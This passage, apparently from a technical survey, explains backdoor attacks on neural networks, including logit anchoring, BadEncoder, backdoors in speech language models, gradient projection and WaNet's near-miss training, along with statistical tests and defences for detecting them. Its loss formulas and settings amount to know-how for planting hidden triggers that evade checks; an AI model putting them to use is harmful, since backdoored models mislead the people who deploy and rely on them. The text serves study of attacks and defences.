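The single-pixel trigger lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 points. Suppose a tester knows that an honest model should score 69.1% and checks a suspect model on 50,000 new images. The standard error, which is the typical random variation from the choice of images, is

√(0.691 × 0.309 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points.

The drop is thus about one standard error. A clean model would score 68.9% or lower in about one such test in six, so the result would give the tester no good reason to reject the model. The tester would need more than 200,000 images for a drop of 0.2 points to equal two standard errors. The toy's drop of 0.4 points is already nearly two standard errors. A clean model would show a drop at least that large in about one test in 40, so the result might prompt the tester to check further.

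The other tasks had much smaller test sets. The face counter lost 0.4 points of accuracy on 2,444 images, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. The review classifier lost 0.1 points on 5,000 reviews, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Both losses are smaller than their standard errors, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell slightly or not at all.

A tester who has a reference model can do better by running both models on the same images. Most of the variation in a single accuracy figure comes from how many hard images are in the sample, and hard images lower both scores. The difference between the scores depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

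Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 500 of the 50,000 images, the reference model on 300 and the suspect on 200. The difference is 100 images, or 0.2 percentage points. If the models were equally accurate, which one was right on each of the 500 would be like a coin toss, and the difference would typically be about √500, or 22 images. The observed difference is more than four times that. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. If the tester had instead measured each model on a separate set of 50,000 images, the typical difference due to chance would be about 146 images, and a difference of 100 would be unremarkable.

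The test becomes less sensitive as the models disagree more. With 5,000 disagreements, the typical difference due to chance is 71 images, so a difference of 100 is weak evidence. When Zhang and colleagues trained a BadNet from scratch, either it or the clean model, but not both, was right on about 4.5% of images. At that rate, a difference of 100 would be about twice the typical difference due to chance.

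Even a clear result would show only that the models differ in accuracy, not why. A victim of altered code may also lack a suitable reference model, because every model trained with the same library would contain the backdoor.

### Several backdoors at once

The blind number reader had two backdoors, and later researchers have used similar methods to plant more. *SPBA* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied MGDA to networks that recognise spoken commands, using the speaker's voice or emotion as triggers. With three triggers in one network, accuracy on clean recordings changed by 1.47 points without MGDA and 0.42 with it. However, the version without MGDA used 750 poisoned recordings and the version with it used 360, so part of the improvement may come from using fewer poisoned recordings.

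Another method, gradient projection, changes the gradients themselves. It is usually called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". *MAdam* (2026) summarises the standard rule. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, so a step to lower one loss raises the other. For each conflicting pair, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. In the earlier example, the main gradient (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5) and the backdoor gradient (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1.5), which lowers the main loss at a rate of 0.5 and the backdoor loss at a rate of 1.

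Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pmeta-TLA*, use a one-sided version for speech networks with several backdoors. They leave the main gradient alone and correct only the backdoor gradients:

if ∇B · ∇C < 0, replace ∇B with ∇B − (∇B · ∇C / ‖∇C‖²) · ∇C.

In the example, the backdoor gradient again becomes (0, 1), but the sum is now (1, 1). The main loss falls at a rate of 1, as it would without a backdoor, while the backdoor loss does not change to first order. The one-sided rule therefore fully protects the main task to first order, but it does not guarantee that the network learns the backdoor at every step.

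With five backdoors planted at once in four different networks, attacks succeeded 96.7% to 97.5% of the time without projection and 98.8% to 99.5% with it. Huang, Yao and colleagues describe the gain as about 1%, although their figures show about two percentage points. They do not report clean accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear how well projection protected the main task, which was its purpose.

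Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, backdoored robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The trigger was an extra object in the scene, and the backdoor was meant to make the robot pick up that object and put it on a plate, whatever the instruction. Only 1% of the training demonstrations contained the trigger. In ordinary training, where the clean and backdoor tasks update the same parameters, their gradients conflicted 68% of the time. Two tasks can therefore interfere during training even when no single input has two different correct answers.

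To reduce the interference, they trained one small add-on module on the clean demonstrations and another on the poisoned ones, then merged both into the model. Adding a form of gradient projection to this setup raised success on normal tasks from 89.4% to 92.2%, and success at the attacker's task from 74.6% to 78.6%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so both gains are only about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. The evidence for the whole method is stronger, since it raised normal success from 89.2% to 95.2% and the attacker's success from 68.8% to 86.4% compared with a single shared module. A published evaluation of the clean model gives 97.6% normal success, so the attack still reduced normal performance somewhat.

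Image generators can hold far more backdoors. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers who modified the same generator one after another and planted up to 500 trigger-target pairs in total. One trigger word, placed in front of "sunglass", produced a picture of a sandwich. When earlier methods were used to plant that many pairs, the pairs interfered with one another and spoiled ordinary pictures. The researchers searched for trigger words that disturbed other concepts as little as possible, then trained the generator on several losses in two stages. With all 500 pairs planted, 95.1% of triggered pictures showed the target, according to an automatic measure on one large collection of prompts. By the same measure, 93.4% of ordinary pictures matched their prompts, compared with 95.9% for the clean generator.

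Their loss weights were fixed, and performance stayed high over a fairly broad range of values. An attacker who can run the training and check the result evidently has less need for automatic weights than a blind attacker. The choice of triggers mattered more than the weights. In a test with 50 pairs, the full method kept 93.9% of ordinary pictures correct, compared with 25.0% for random trigger words and the same multi-task training. The full method was less reliable on captions made from ImageNet labels. With 50 pairs, only 61.7% of ordinary pictures matched these captions, compared with 94.4% for the clean generator, and a user would probably notice such a large drop.

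### Protecting the training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular open-source libraries for training models and found that the tests of the loss code checked only the shape of the result. Such a test confirms that the code returns a single number, for example, but not that the number is right. The values are hard to test because they vary with the hardware and with random choices during training. Manual review was therefore the only defence against malicious changes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov urge developers to review each code change carefully and to write automated tests that look for backdoor code.

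The attack uses extra time and memory during training because it has to run the triggered copies through the network and compute additional gradients. Normal use varies with the hardware and batch size, so a developer could recognise the extra load only by knowing how much time and memory the same training should take on the same machine. The attack can also reduce the load by acting on only some of the batches.

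Certified robustness, a defence developed against adversarial examples, would stop some of these backdoors. It guarantees mathematically that changing an input by less than a certain amount does not alter the model's output, so a trigger smaller than that limit cannot work. It does not cover triggers such as a toy in the scene or a name in a review. The guarantee also has a drawback, because some small changes ought to alter the output. For instance, adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1 can turn it into a 7.

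Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph, the record of every operation that leads from the input to the loss. Training software already builds this record to compute gradients. An additional loss requires another pass through the network, which appears in the graph as extra operations. In their scheme, an expert builds a model's graph once, inspects it and signs it cryptographically. The developer's software then compares the actual graph with the signed one at every training step, because an attack that acts in only some steps can still succeed. Counting calls to the standard loss functions would not be enough, because altered code can compute a loss without calling them.

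Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that displays and compares computational graphs, and used it to show the difference between normal and backdoored training of an ImageNet network. The check assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and that nobody has tampered with the signed graph. An attacker could evade it by updating the model without changing the graph, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov know of no efficient way to do this while preserving accuracy on the main task. The check also does not protect against poisoned data, because that data goes through the same operations as clean data.

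## Logit anchoring, BadEncoder and the copying of a clean model

Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of inputs can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if their mistakes fall on entirely different ones, or on none if they make identical mistakes. Accuracy alone is therefore very little guide to how alike two models are. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, prove that disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates. They also measured it between clean networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, networks with about 94% accuracy gave different labels to 5.7% of the test images. On ImageNet, at about 76% accuracy, the figure was 15.2%. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removed the disagreement on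 ordinary processors, but on graphics processors 3.7% of CIFAR-10 labels still differed, because the hardware does not compute exactly the same way each time.

Disagreement with a reference model is much stronger evidence of tampering when the suspect model is supposed to be that model, or a lightly adjusted copy of it, than when the two were trained separately. If an attacker adds a backdoor to a published model and republishes it, a user who still has the original can run both on the same inputs. Some companies have reason to make this comparison even when they don't suspect tampering. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that predictions that change without becoming more accurate can disrupt systems built around an earlier model. To pass such a check, the attacker has to copy the clean model's answers as well as its accuracy.

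### Global and per-input consistency

Zhang and colleagues, who made the comparison between a clean model and a BadNet trained from scratch, distinguish two kinds of consistency. Global consistency means that overall figures such as clean accuracy stay the same. Per-input consistency (they call it "instance-wise") means that the backdoored model gives the same output as the clean model on each clean input. They measure the second kind in several ways, including the correlation between which inputs the two models get right, the squared distance between their logits, and the KL divergence between their probabilities:

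KL(p‖p\*) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / pᵢ\*)

Here p and p\* are the probabilities that the clean and backdoored models give to each class i. The divergence is zero only if p and p\* are identical. Researchers also use it to compare edited language models with their originals.

The lead author had raised the problem earlier with a different team, in *Neural Network Surgery* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021). They give the example of a chatbot adjusted to answer "happy new year" with the same greeting. Its average quality might not change, yet it might start wishing a happy new year to anyone who writes "I am happy". Their remedy was to change very few parameters. They began by training all of them, and at intervals reset those that had changed least to their original values. On film reviews, ordinary training of all 110 million parameters gave 93.26% clean accuracy and a correlation of 0.697 with the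 clean model. Changing only 1,000 parameters gave 93.49% and 0.941, and the backdoor worked every time in both cases. When they instead changed 100,000 parameters chosen at random, accuracy fell to 65.68% and the backdoor succeeded only 55.84% of the time.

### Anchoring the logits

Logit anchoring acts on the outputs instead. The attacker starts from a trained clean model, keeps a frozen copy of it, and adds a penalty for every change in the logits on clean inputs. For one input, the penalty is

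A = Σ (sᵢ\* − sᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the clean model's logit for class i and sᵢ\* is the backdoored model's. The total loss is

L = 1/(1 + λ) · L_train + λ/(1 + λ) · A

where A is now averaged over the clean examples. L_train is the ordinary loss on clean and triggered examples together, as in BadNets, so this attack has two compensatory terms. The one inside L_train compares the model with the correct labels, and A compares it with the clean model. They pull in different directions on an image that the clean model gets wrong. If it labels a frog as a cat, L_train rewards correcting the mistake and A rewards repeating it.

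Zhang and colleagues show that the penalty also limits the KL divergence. Write εᵢ for the change in the logit of class i. When the changes are small,

KL(p‖p\*) ≈ ½ · Σ pᵢ(εᵢ − ε̄)² ≤ ½ · Σ εᵢ²

where ε̄ is the average change, weighted by the clean probabilities. Suppose the clean logits for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the backdoor changes them to 1.8, 1.2 and 0, the KL divergence is about 0.015, and the bound is ½ · (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. The bound is loose partly because raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, but A penalises it anyway.

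For a linear classifier that starts at a minimum of its clean loss, the average of the middle expression over the data also approximates the rise in that loss. Keeping A small therefore protects both kinds of consistency. This argument applies only to small changes, and only on the inputs the attacker uses to compute A.

### Why the weights barely move

Anchoring relies on a backdoored model existing near the clean one. A fully trained clean model is near a minimum of the clean loss, where the gradient is zero. A small step away from the minimum raises the clean loss only in proportion to the square of the step's size, but it can lower the backdoor loss in proportion to the size itself.

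Let η be the ratio of triggered to clean examples, g the gradient of the backdoor loss at the clean weights, and H the matrix that describes how steeply the clean loss curves in each direction. The new minimum then lies at a displacement of about

δ ≈ −η · H⁻¹g

from the old one. If Q stands for the number gᵀH⁻¹g, the backdoor loss falls by about ηQ and the clean loss rises by about η²Q/2. At η = 0.1, the rise is a twentieth of the fall. Seddik and Seddik's single neuron showed the same pattern, with damage to clean accuracy growing as the square of the poisoned share.

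The displacement is small when the trigger is strong and lies along a feature that hardly varies in clean data, such as a blank corner of an image or a rare word. Most triggers that researchers use fit this description. Zhang and colleagues explain why training finds this nearby solution rather than another by drawing on earlier studies of gradient descent. Those studies suggest that the time needed to reach a solution grows exponentially with its distance, and that a solution in a wide valley is hard to leave.

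Their measurements fit this account. A BadNet trained from random weights on the full CIFAR-10 data ended at a distance of 44.10 from the clean model (the square root of the summed squared differences between parameters), while one trained from the clean model on the same data ended at 2.11. Researchers call small changes like the second "adversarial weight perturbations".

Small changes in the weights do not guarantee small changes in behaviour, however. With only 640 training images, a method that penalised weight distance directly moved the weights by 0.88, while anchoring moved them by 1.33. The anchored model's outputs were nevertheless closer to the original model's, with less than a quarter of the KL divergence.

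### How well anchoring preserved the clean model

Most of the experiments gave the attacker a clean model and very little data, either 640 images or 64 sentences. The image trigger was a pattern of five pixels, and the text trigger was the meaningless word "cf".

| Task | Clean model's accuracy (%) | Accuracy with BadNets → anchoring (%) | KL with BadNets → anchoring | Attack success with BadNets → anchoring (%) |
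|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 94.72 | 93.58 → 94.41 | 0.071 → 0.014 | 97.63 → 97.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 78.79 | 75.90 → 78.30 | 0.273 → 0.046 | 96.30 → 94.10 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 66.27 | 53.39 → 55.42 | 0.684 → 0.573 | 90.05 → 88.39 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.59 | 78.91 → 84.85 | 1.009 → 0.702 | 99.96 → 99.88 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.32 | 87.61 → 88.53 | 0.367 → 0.210 | 99.77 → 99.66 |

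On CIFAR-10, anchoring recovered most of the accuracy that BadNets lost and cut the KL divergence to a fifth. It also raised the correlation between which images the clean and backdoored models got right from 0.697 to 0.859. These correlations imply that only one of the two models was right on about 340 of the 10,000 test images with BadNets and about 145 with anchoring.

The anchored model's drop of 0.31 points is about 1.4 standard errors on 10,000 images, so a tester without the original model would have little evidence of tampering. A tester who has the original can use McNemar's test. The net loss of 31 images out of 145 disagreements is well beyond the 12 or so typical of chance. With the full training data, the anchored model scored 94.93%, slightly above the clean one, so an attacker who has that data can avoid the drop.

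Training a backdoored model to match the logits of any competent clean network is enough to protect its accuracy, but protecting individual answers requires the logits of the original model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the frozen copy of the original with a different clean network of the same design, accuracy was 94.52%, slightly better than with anchoring, but the KL divergence was 0.055, about four times as high.

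Anchoring preserves accuracy less well when the attacker has too little data. With 64 sentences from IMDB film reviews, accuracy with anchoring fell from 93.59% to 84.85% in one unlucky run. The average over five runs was 89.38%, compared with 79.70% for BadNets, but a user who knew the original accuracy would still notice a loss of four points. A version of the surgery method also had a lower KL divergence on these reviews (0.534) than anchoring did. The penalty directly constrains the logits only on the attacker's 64 sentences. Results on Tiny-ImageNet probably suffered for the same reason, as 640 images provide only about three for each class.

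A larger weight λ on the anchoring term brings the model closer to the original, but beyond some point the backdoor begins to fail. On CIFAR-100, where λ was 5, anchoring lowered attack success by 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues searched a grid of values for each task and recommend the one with the highest sum of clean accuracy and attack success. The chosen values ranged from 0.02 to 5, so the anchoring term had between 2% and 83% of the total weight.

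### Removing an anchored backdoor

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove the CIFAR-10 backdoors using 2,000 clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data, completely removed the backdoor from the BadNet trained from scratch, only partly removed it from the BadNet trained from the clean model, and failed to remove it from the anchored model. A plausible reason for the failure is that the anchored model already behaves almost exactly like a clean model on clean images, so fine-tuning has almost no error to correct.

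Neural attention distillation did much better. It also trains the suspect model on clean images, but the model learns to match the internal activity of a second, clean network, called the teacher, as well as the labels. It removed the backdoor completely from the BadNet trained from scratch and almost completely from the other two. However, the teacher in this test was the same size as the suspect model, and a defender who has such a network could use it instead of the suspect model.

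### BadEncoder: a backdoor without a classifier

Logit anchoring needs a classifier, because only a classifier has logits. Many developers now start from an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A large company trains the encoder on unlabelled images so that similar images have similar vectors. Other people then train small "downstream" classifiers on these vectors for tasks such as reading traffic signs. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) puts the backdoor into the encoder before any of these classifiers exist. The attacker has a clean encoder, a collection of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target, such as a truck, but has no access to the downstream data or training.

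Let f be the clean encoder, f′ the backdoored one, r the picture of the truck and T the operation that inserts the trigger. Similarity, written s, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The loss has three terms:

L₀ = −average of s(f′(T(x)), f′(r))

L₁ = −s(f′(r), f(r))

L₂ = −average of s(f′(x), f(x))

L = L₀ + λ₁ · L₁ + λ₂ · L₂

The averages run over the unlabelled images x. L₀ trains the encoder to give triggered images the same features as the truck, and L₁ keeps the truck's features close to those the clean encoder produced. Jia and colleagues call the two together the effectiveness loss. L₂, the utility loss, keeps the features of every clean image close to the originals, much as anchoring does with logits, and it needs no labels. A downstream classifier that recognises the truck should then label any triggered image "truck", even though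 its own training data and code were clean.

The next table gives results for an encoder that Jia and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images and for CLIP, OpenAI's encoder trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The CLIP results are for "zero-shot" classification, in which the system, without training a classifier, picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a truck", has features closest to those of the image. In both columns of results, the clean encoder's result is before the arrow and the backdoored encoder's is after it.

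| Encoder | Downstream task | Clean accuracy (%) | Images with the trigger labelled as the target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.84 → 82.27 | 2.79 → 98.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 58.50 → 69.32 | 37.53 → 99.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 76.14 → 76.18 | 10.38 → 99.73 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Traffic signs | 29.83 → 29.84 | 1.96 → 99.82 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | House numbers | 11.73 → 11.16 | 53.55 → 100.00 |
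| CLIP, zero-shot | Everyday objects | 94.60 → 92.80 | 10.08 → 99.96 |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean encoder's in most cases, with two exceptions. One was house numbers, where the backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder was almost 11 points better than the clean one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training improved its features for these cluttered images. Users would not complain about the improvement, but anyone comparing the two encoders would notice it. It also shows that the features had changed considerably on a kind of image absent from the attacker's collection.

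The other exception is CLIP's loss of 1.8 points in zero-shot classification of everyday objects. When users trained a classifier on CLIP's features for the same task, the loss was only 0.4 points. A trained classifier can adapt to features that have shifted a little, whereas zero-shot classification compares them with text descriptions whose features haven't changed. Feature copying therefore has to be more exact when no classifier is trained afterwards.

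### What each term contributes

Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, using the CIFAR-10 encoder and the everyday objects. A classifier built on the clean encoder scored 76.14%.

| Term removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18 | 99.73 |
| L₀ (triggered images match the truck) | 76.48 | 9.48 |
| L₁ (the truck keeps its features) | 75.85 | 59.15 |
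| L₂ (clean images keep their features) | 50.08 | 9.09 |

Removing the utility loss made the attack fail and lowered accuracy. An encoder that gave every image the truck's original features would satisfy L₀ and L₁ perfectly, but no classifier could tell its images apart. The actual encoder did not go that far, since accuracy was still 50%, but the downstream classifier no longer recognised the truck, so images with features similar to the truck's did not get the target label either. In this attack, the utility loss therefore helps the backdoor work as well as hiding it.

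A compensatory term protects only the task on which the attacker computes it. *BadBone* (2026) attacks large image models that people adapt with learned visual prompts. It uses separate terms for the model's original task and the attacker's target task. Without the target-task term, accuracy on the original task was 66.54%, near the clean model's 69.76%, but accuracy on the target task fell to 10.50%.

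BadEncoder's weak point is the reference picture, because the attacker cannot know how someone else's classifier will label it. When three pictures of trucks were each used alone, the attack success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The downstream classifier had misclassified the second and third pictures. Using all three together gave a success rate of 99.24%, because one correctly classified picture is enough.

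The attacker's collection of unlabelled images matters less. When Jia and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 photographs of food, accuracy on everyday objects was 75.99% and attack success was 98.15%, although success on house numbers dropped to 84.80%. An attacker who lacks labelled reviews is much worse off than one who needs only images, which can be of any kind.

Later attacks keep the same design. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes backdoors in the text encoder of models like CLIP using one loss term that moves triggered features to the target and another that keeps clean features in place. *FIDA* (2026), an attack on face encoders, keeps both of BadEncoder's comparisons with the clean encoder under the name "fidelity losses".

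### What feature copying leaves exposed

The utility loss constrains only clean images, and the triggered ones end up with very similar features. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, measured the average similarity between the features of different images. For clean images it was 0.22 in a clean encoder and 0.24 in a backdoored one. Adding the trigger raised it to only 0.29 in the clean encoder, but to 0.99 in the backdoored one. Their detector searches for a small patch that makes the features of many different images nearly identical. This search needs neither labels nor a downstream classifier.

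Testing a downstream classifier instead is less reliable. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, flags a classifier when its anomaly score exceeds 2. Feng and colleagues obtained 2.18 for a house-number classifier that included the attacker's target class, but only 1.23 and 1.49 for two classifiers that did not. Jia and colleagues had obtained 1.34 for a house-number classifier that also included the target class, so the test can miss the backdoor even then.

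A user can also compare the suspect encoder with encoders from other sources. Separately trained encoders produce different feature vectors, but mostly give similar features to the same pairs of images. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a network on clean images to score how well the suspect encoder's features for an image fit those from trusted encoders. A ship with a trigger has truck-like features in the suspect encoder and ship-like features in the others. Copying a clean model more exactly on clean images does not help the attacker, because the mismatch appears on the triggered image. However, the mathematical guarantee applies to features from randomly mismatched images, and an attacker might find a target whose features fit better than those.

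### How backdoors pass through a speech model

In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether a backdoor in one component always reaches the finished system, as BadEncoder's results might suggest. They used a speech language model, which answers questions about a recording. An audio encoder turns the sound into features, a small network called the connector converts them into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The trigger was the click of a typewriter key. In one attack it made the model transcribe any recording as a fixed sentence, and in another it made the model describe any speaker as angry.

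Fortier and colleagues used poisoned data with no separate compensatory loss. When they trained all three components on this data, transcription remained as good as before, with 2.1% of words wrong compared with 2.5% for the clean system. Accuracy on emotions was 64.2%, compared with 61.2%. They then varied which components they trained on the poisoned data.

| Poisoned component | Other components | Success, transcription (%) | Success, emotion (%) |
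|---|---|---|---|
| All three | – | 99.2 | 93.7 |
| Encoder | Clean and frozen | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Connector | Clean and frozen | 59.0 | 85.3 |
| Language model | Clean and frozen | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| Encoder, reused | Retrained on clean data | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Connector, reused | Retrained on clean data | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| Language model, reused | Retrained on clean data | 0.0 | 17.2 |

The encoder alone could carry either backdoor, as long as the other components stayed fixed. The last three rows more closely resemble a developer downloading one backdoored component and training the rest. Only the emotion backdoor in the encoder survived this training. The other two emotion results are close to random guessing among six emotions.

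The transcription backdoor disappeared in the retrained connector. In the poisoned encoder, the click lowered the similarity between a recording's features with and without the trigger from almost 1 to 0.62, but after the connector the features were almost identical again. For emotion, the similarity recovered only to 0.93. Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training overrides a false transcript because it clearly contradicts the recording, but is less able to override a false emotion because a voice can plausibly sound both frightened and angry.

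The contrast with BadEncoder, whose backdoors survived clean downstream training more than 98% of the time in the CIFAR-10 tests above, probably also has another cause. BadEncoder gives triggered images the features of a real truck and holds them in place, so a classifier that learns to recognise trucks learns the backdoor too. The poisoned speech encoder learned its trigger features together with a particular connector and language model. Training a new connector on clean recordings would not teach it to treat those features as a sign of the target.

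Normal performance was also less stable in these partial attacks. Accuracy on emotions ranged from 46.4% to 70.6%, depending on which data each component was trained on, and a user who expected 61.2% would question the lower figure. Finding the poisoned recordings in the training data was harder. A standard defence sorts the examples of the target class into two groups by their features, on the assumption that the poisoned ones will form their own group. In most of the attacks, the two groups separated men from women instead. Sorting into four groups did isolate the poisoned recordings, but Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, knowing which recordings they had poisoned.

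## WaNet and training on near-miss triggers

A compensatory loss preserves normal behaviour only on the kinds of input for which the attacker computes it, and ordinary training data contains almost nothing that resembles the trigger. The backdoor can therefore activate on many inputs that merely look like triggered ones, even when the clean and backdoor losses are both close to zero.

Suppose the trigger is four bright pixels in a dark corner, and one neuron detects it by adding up their brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The total is 0 on clean images and 4 on triggered ones, so any threshold between 0 and 4 separates them. If training settles on a threshold of 2, any three of the four pixels will set off the backdoor. The attacker can tighten the rule by adding near misses to the training data, here images with three bright pixels and their correct labels. The threshold then has to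 be above 3. The rule is still not exact, because with a threshold of 3.5 the neuron also fires on four pixels at 90% brightness, which add up to 3.6.

Real networks also learn loose rules. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted 3×3-pixel triggers in image classifiers, then searched for other patterns of that size that produced the target label. They found a range of working patterns for a single trigger, and many succeeded more often than the original. A network trained on a checkerboard trigger also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between.

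*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports the same problem with objects that people wear. When the trigger for a face-recognition network was a bandana, more than half of 26 other accessories set off the backdoor over 50% of the time. Headbands and hats were among the worst. When the trigger was a pair of sunglasses, the 26 accessories set off the backdoor only 20% of the time on average, because three of the ten people in the clean training data happened to wear glasses and their photographs served as near misses. Without those three people, each of 15 other pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time. For the bandana, adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas greatly reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

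A loose trigger makes the attacker's backdoor easier to detect. It increases leakage, so the model's owner may notice strange errors, and it gives a tester many patterns to find by chance instead of one.

### A third term in the loss

Two attacks from VinAI Research, a Vietnamese laboratory, made near misses a regular part of training. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave every image its own trigger. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, used a single trigger, a slight warping of the whole image. In both attacks, the training code assigns each example at random to one of three groups, so the average loss is

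L = (1 − a − n) · C + a · B + n · N

where C and B are the clean and backdoor losses as before, a is the share of triggered examples and n the share of near misses. C protects clean accuracy and B creates the backdoor. The new term, N, is the average loss on near misses with their correct labels, and it confines the backdoor to the real trigger.

N is a second compensatory loss. A near miss counts as a clean input because it lacks the real trigger, but C almost never covers inputs of this kind. The weights on C, B and N were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the input-aware attack, and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 in WaNet.

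### A different trigger for each image

In the input-aware attack, a second network called the generator takes an image and produces a coloured pattern to lay over it. A near miss is an image with a pattern made for a different image. The classifier must output the target label when the pattern matches the image and the correct label when it doesn't, so it cannot rely on the pattern alone.

The generator could defeat this scheme by producing the same pattern for every image. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "diversity loss":

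D = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are two images and g(x) and g(x′) are their patterns. D is large when different images get similar patterns. The generator and the classifier train together on the sum of L and D.

Nguyen and Tran removed these terms in turn on CIFAR-10. Without the near-miss term, accuracy on near misses fell from 88% to about 10%. One CIFAR-10 image in ten belongs to the target class, so a network would score 10% if it output the target class for any image containing one of the generator's patterns. Clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same, so measuring only those would not have revealed the difference.

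Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern for every image. The same altered image could therefore have two labels, one as a triggered example and one as a near miss, and training failed, with all three accuracies stuck at 10%. With both terms removed, the result was an ordinary BadNet.

### One warp for every image

WaNet's trigger is a warp that shifts the image's existing pixels by small, smoothly varying amounts, as if the image were printed on a slightly stretched rubber sheet. The attacker chooses one warp and uses it on every image. To create the near misses, the training code adds random noise to the shifts and keeps the correct labels.

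The next table shows the results of both attacks when every triggered image has the same target. The traffic signs are German, and the face task is to sort photographs of celebrities into eight classes by features such as smiling.

| Attack | Data | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | Handwritten digits | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
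| Input-aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| Input-aware | Traffic signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| WaNet | Handwritten digits | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| WaNet | Traffic signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| WaNet | Faces | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

Nguyen and Tran say the clean accuracies equal those of networks without a backdoor. The two CIFAR-10 accuracies are close to the 94.72% of Zhang and colleagues' clean model.

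WaNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.6 points lower on near misses than on clean images, compared with 6.5 points lower for the input-aware attack. Some of that 6.5-point drop may not be leakage, because a mismatched pattern also covers part of the picture and can cause ordinary mistakes, which accuracy alone does not distinguish from false alarms.

When trained without near misses, WaNet had similar clean accuracy and attack success but learned the wrong rule. Nguyen and Tran searched for the smallest pattern that would make the network classify any CIFAR-10 image as the target, "airplane", and found that a few scattered dots were enough. The network was evidently responding to fine traces that warping leaves in individual pixels. Near misses contain similar traces but have correct labels, so training on them made the traces useless as a signal. With near misses included, the smallest pattern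 was about as large as for a clean network. In both attacks, the near-miss term also helped the network pass detectors that look for one small pattern effective on every image.

### Whether people notice the warp

Nguyen and Tran mixed 25 traffic-sign images with 25 triggered copies and asked 40 people which of the 50 were genuine. The participants had first learned how the attack works. They were wrong on 28.0% of the images with WaNet, where guessing would have given 50%, and on at most 7.7% with four earlier kinds of trigger.

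The 28.0% combines two kinds of error. People accepted 38.6% of the warped images as genuine and rejected 17.4% of the genuine ones. The warp is much harder to see than a patch, but people who know what to look for can often find it. In one image, for example, they could detect it because a round sign was not quite round. Someone with no reason to suspect an attack would presumably do worse.

The attack also depends on the attacker's control of training. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues tested WaNet for a separate *SoK* on the characteristics of triggers. They retrained only some layers of existing networks and poisoned at most 2% of the data. WaNet's success rate never exceeded 59%, while an ordinary patch reached 99%. With 0.5% poisoned, WaNet reached at most 12%.

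### Alternative triggers

Training on near misses can teach a network to ignore only the kinds of look-alike trigger that the attacker includes. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that backdoor training inevitably leaves other ways to activate the backdoor. They define these "alternative triggers" as changes to an image that look different from the training trigger but have the same effect inside the network.

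They argue that many different images must have similar features, because their networks reduce the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features just before the last layer. The trigger moves an image's features in a certain direction, and the last layer learns to output the target class when they have moved far enough. Any other change that moves them as far in that direction should therefore also activate the backdoor. Abad and colleagues compare this with a hash function, which also maps many inputs to one output. Cryptographers design hash functions to make such collisions hard to find, but backdoor training includes no such safeguard.

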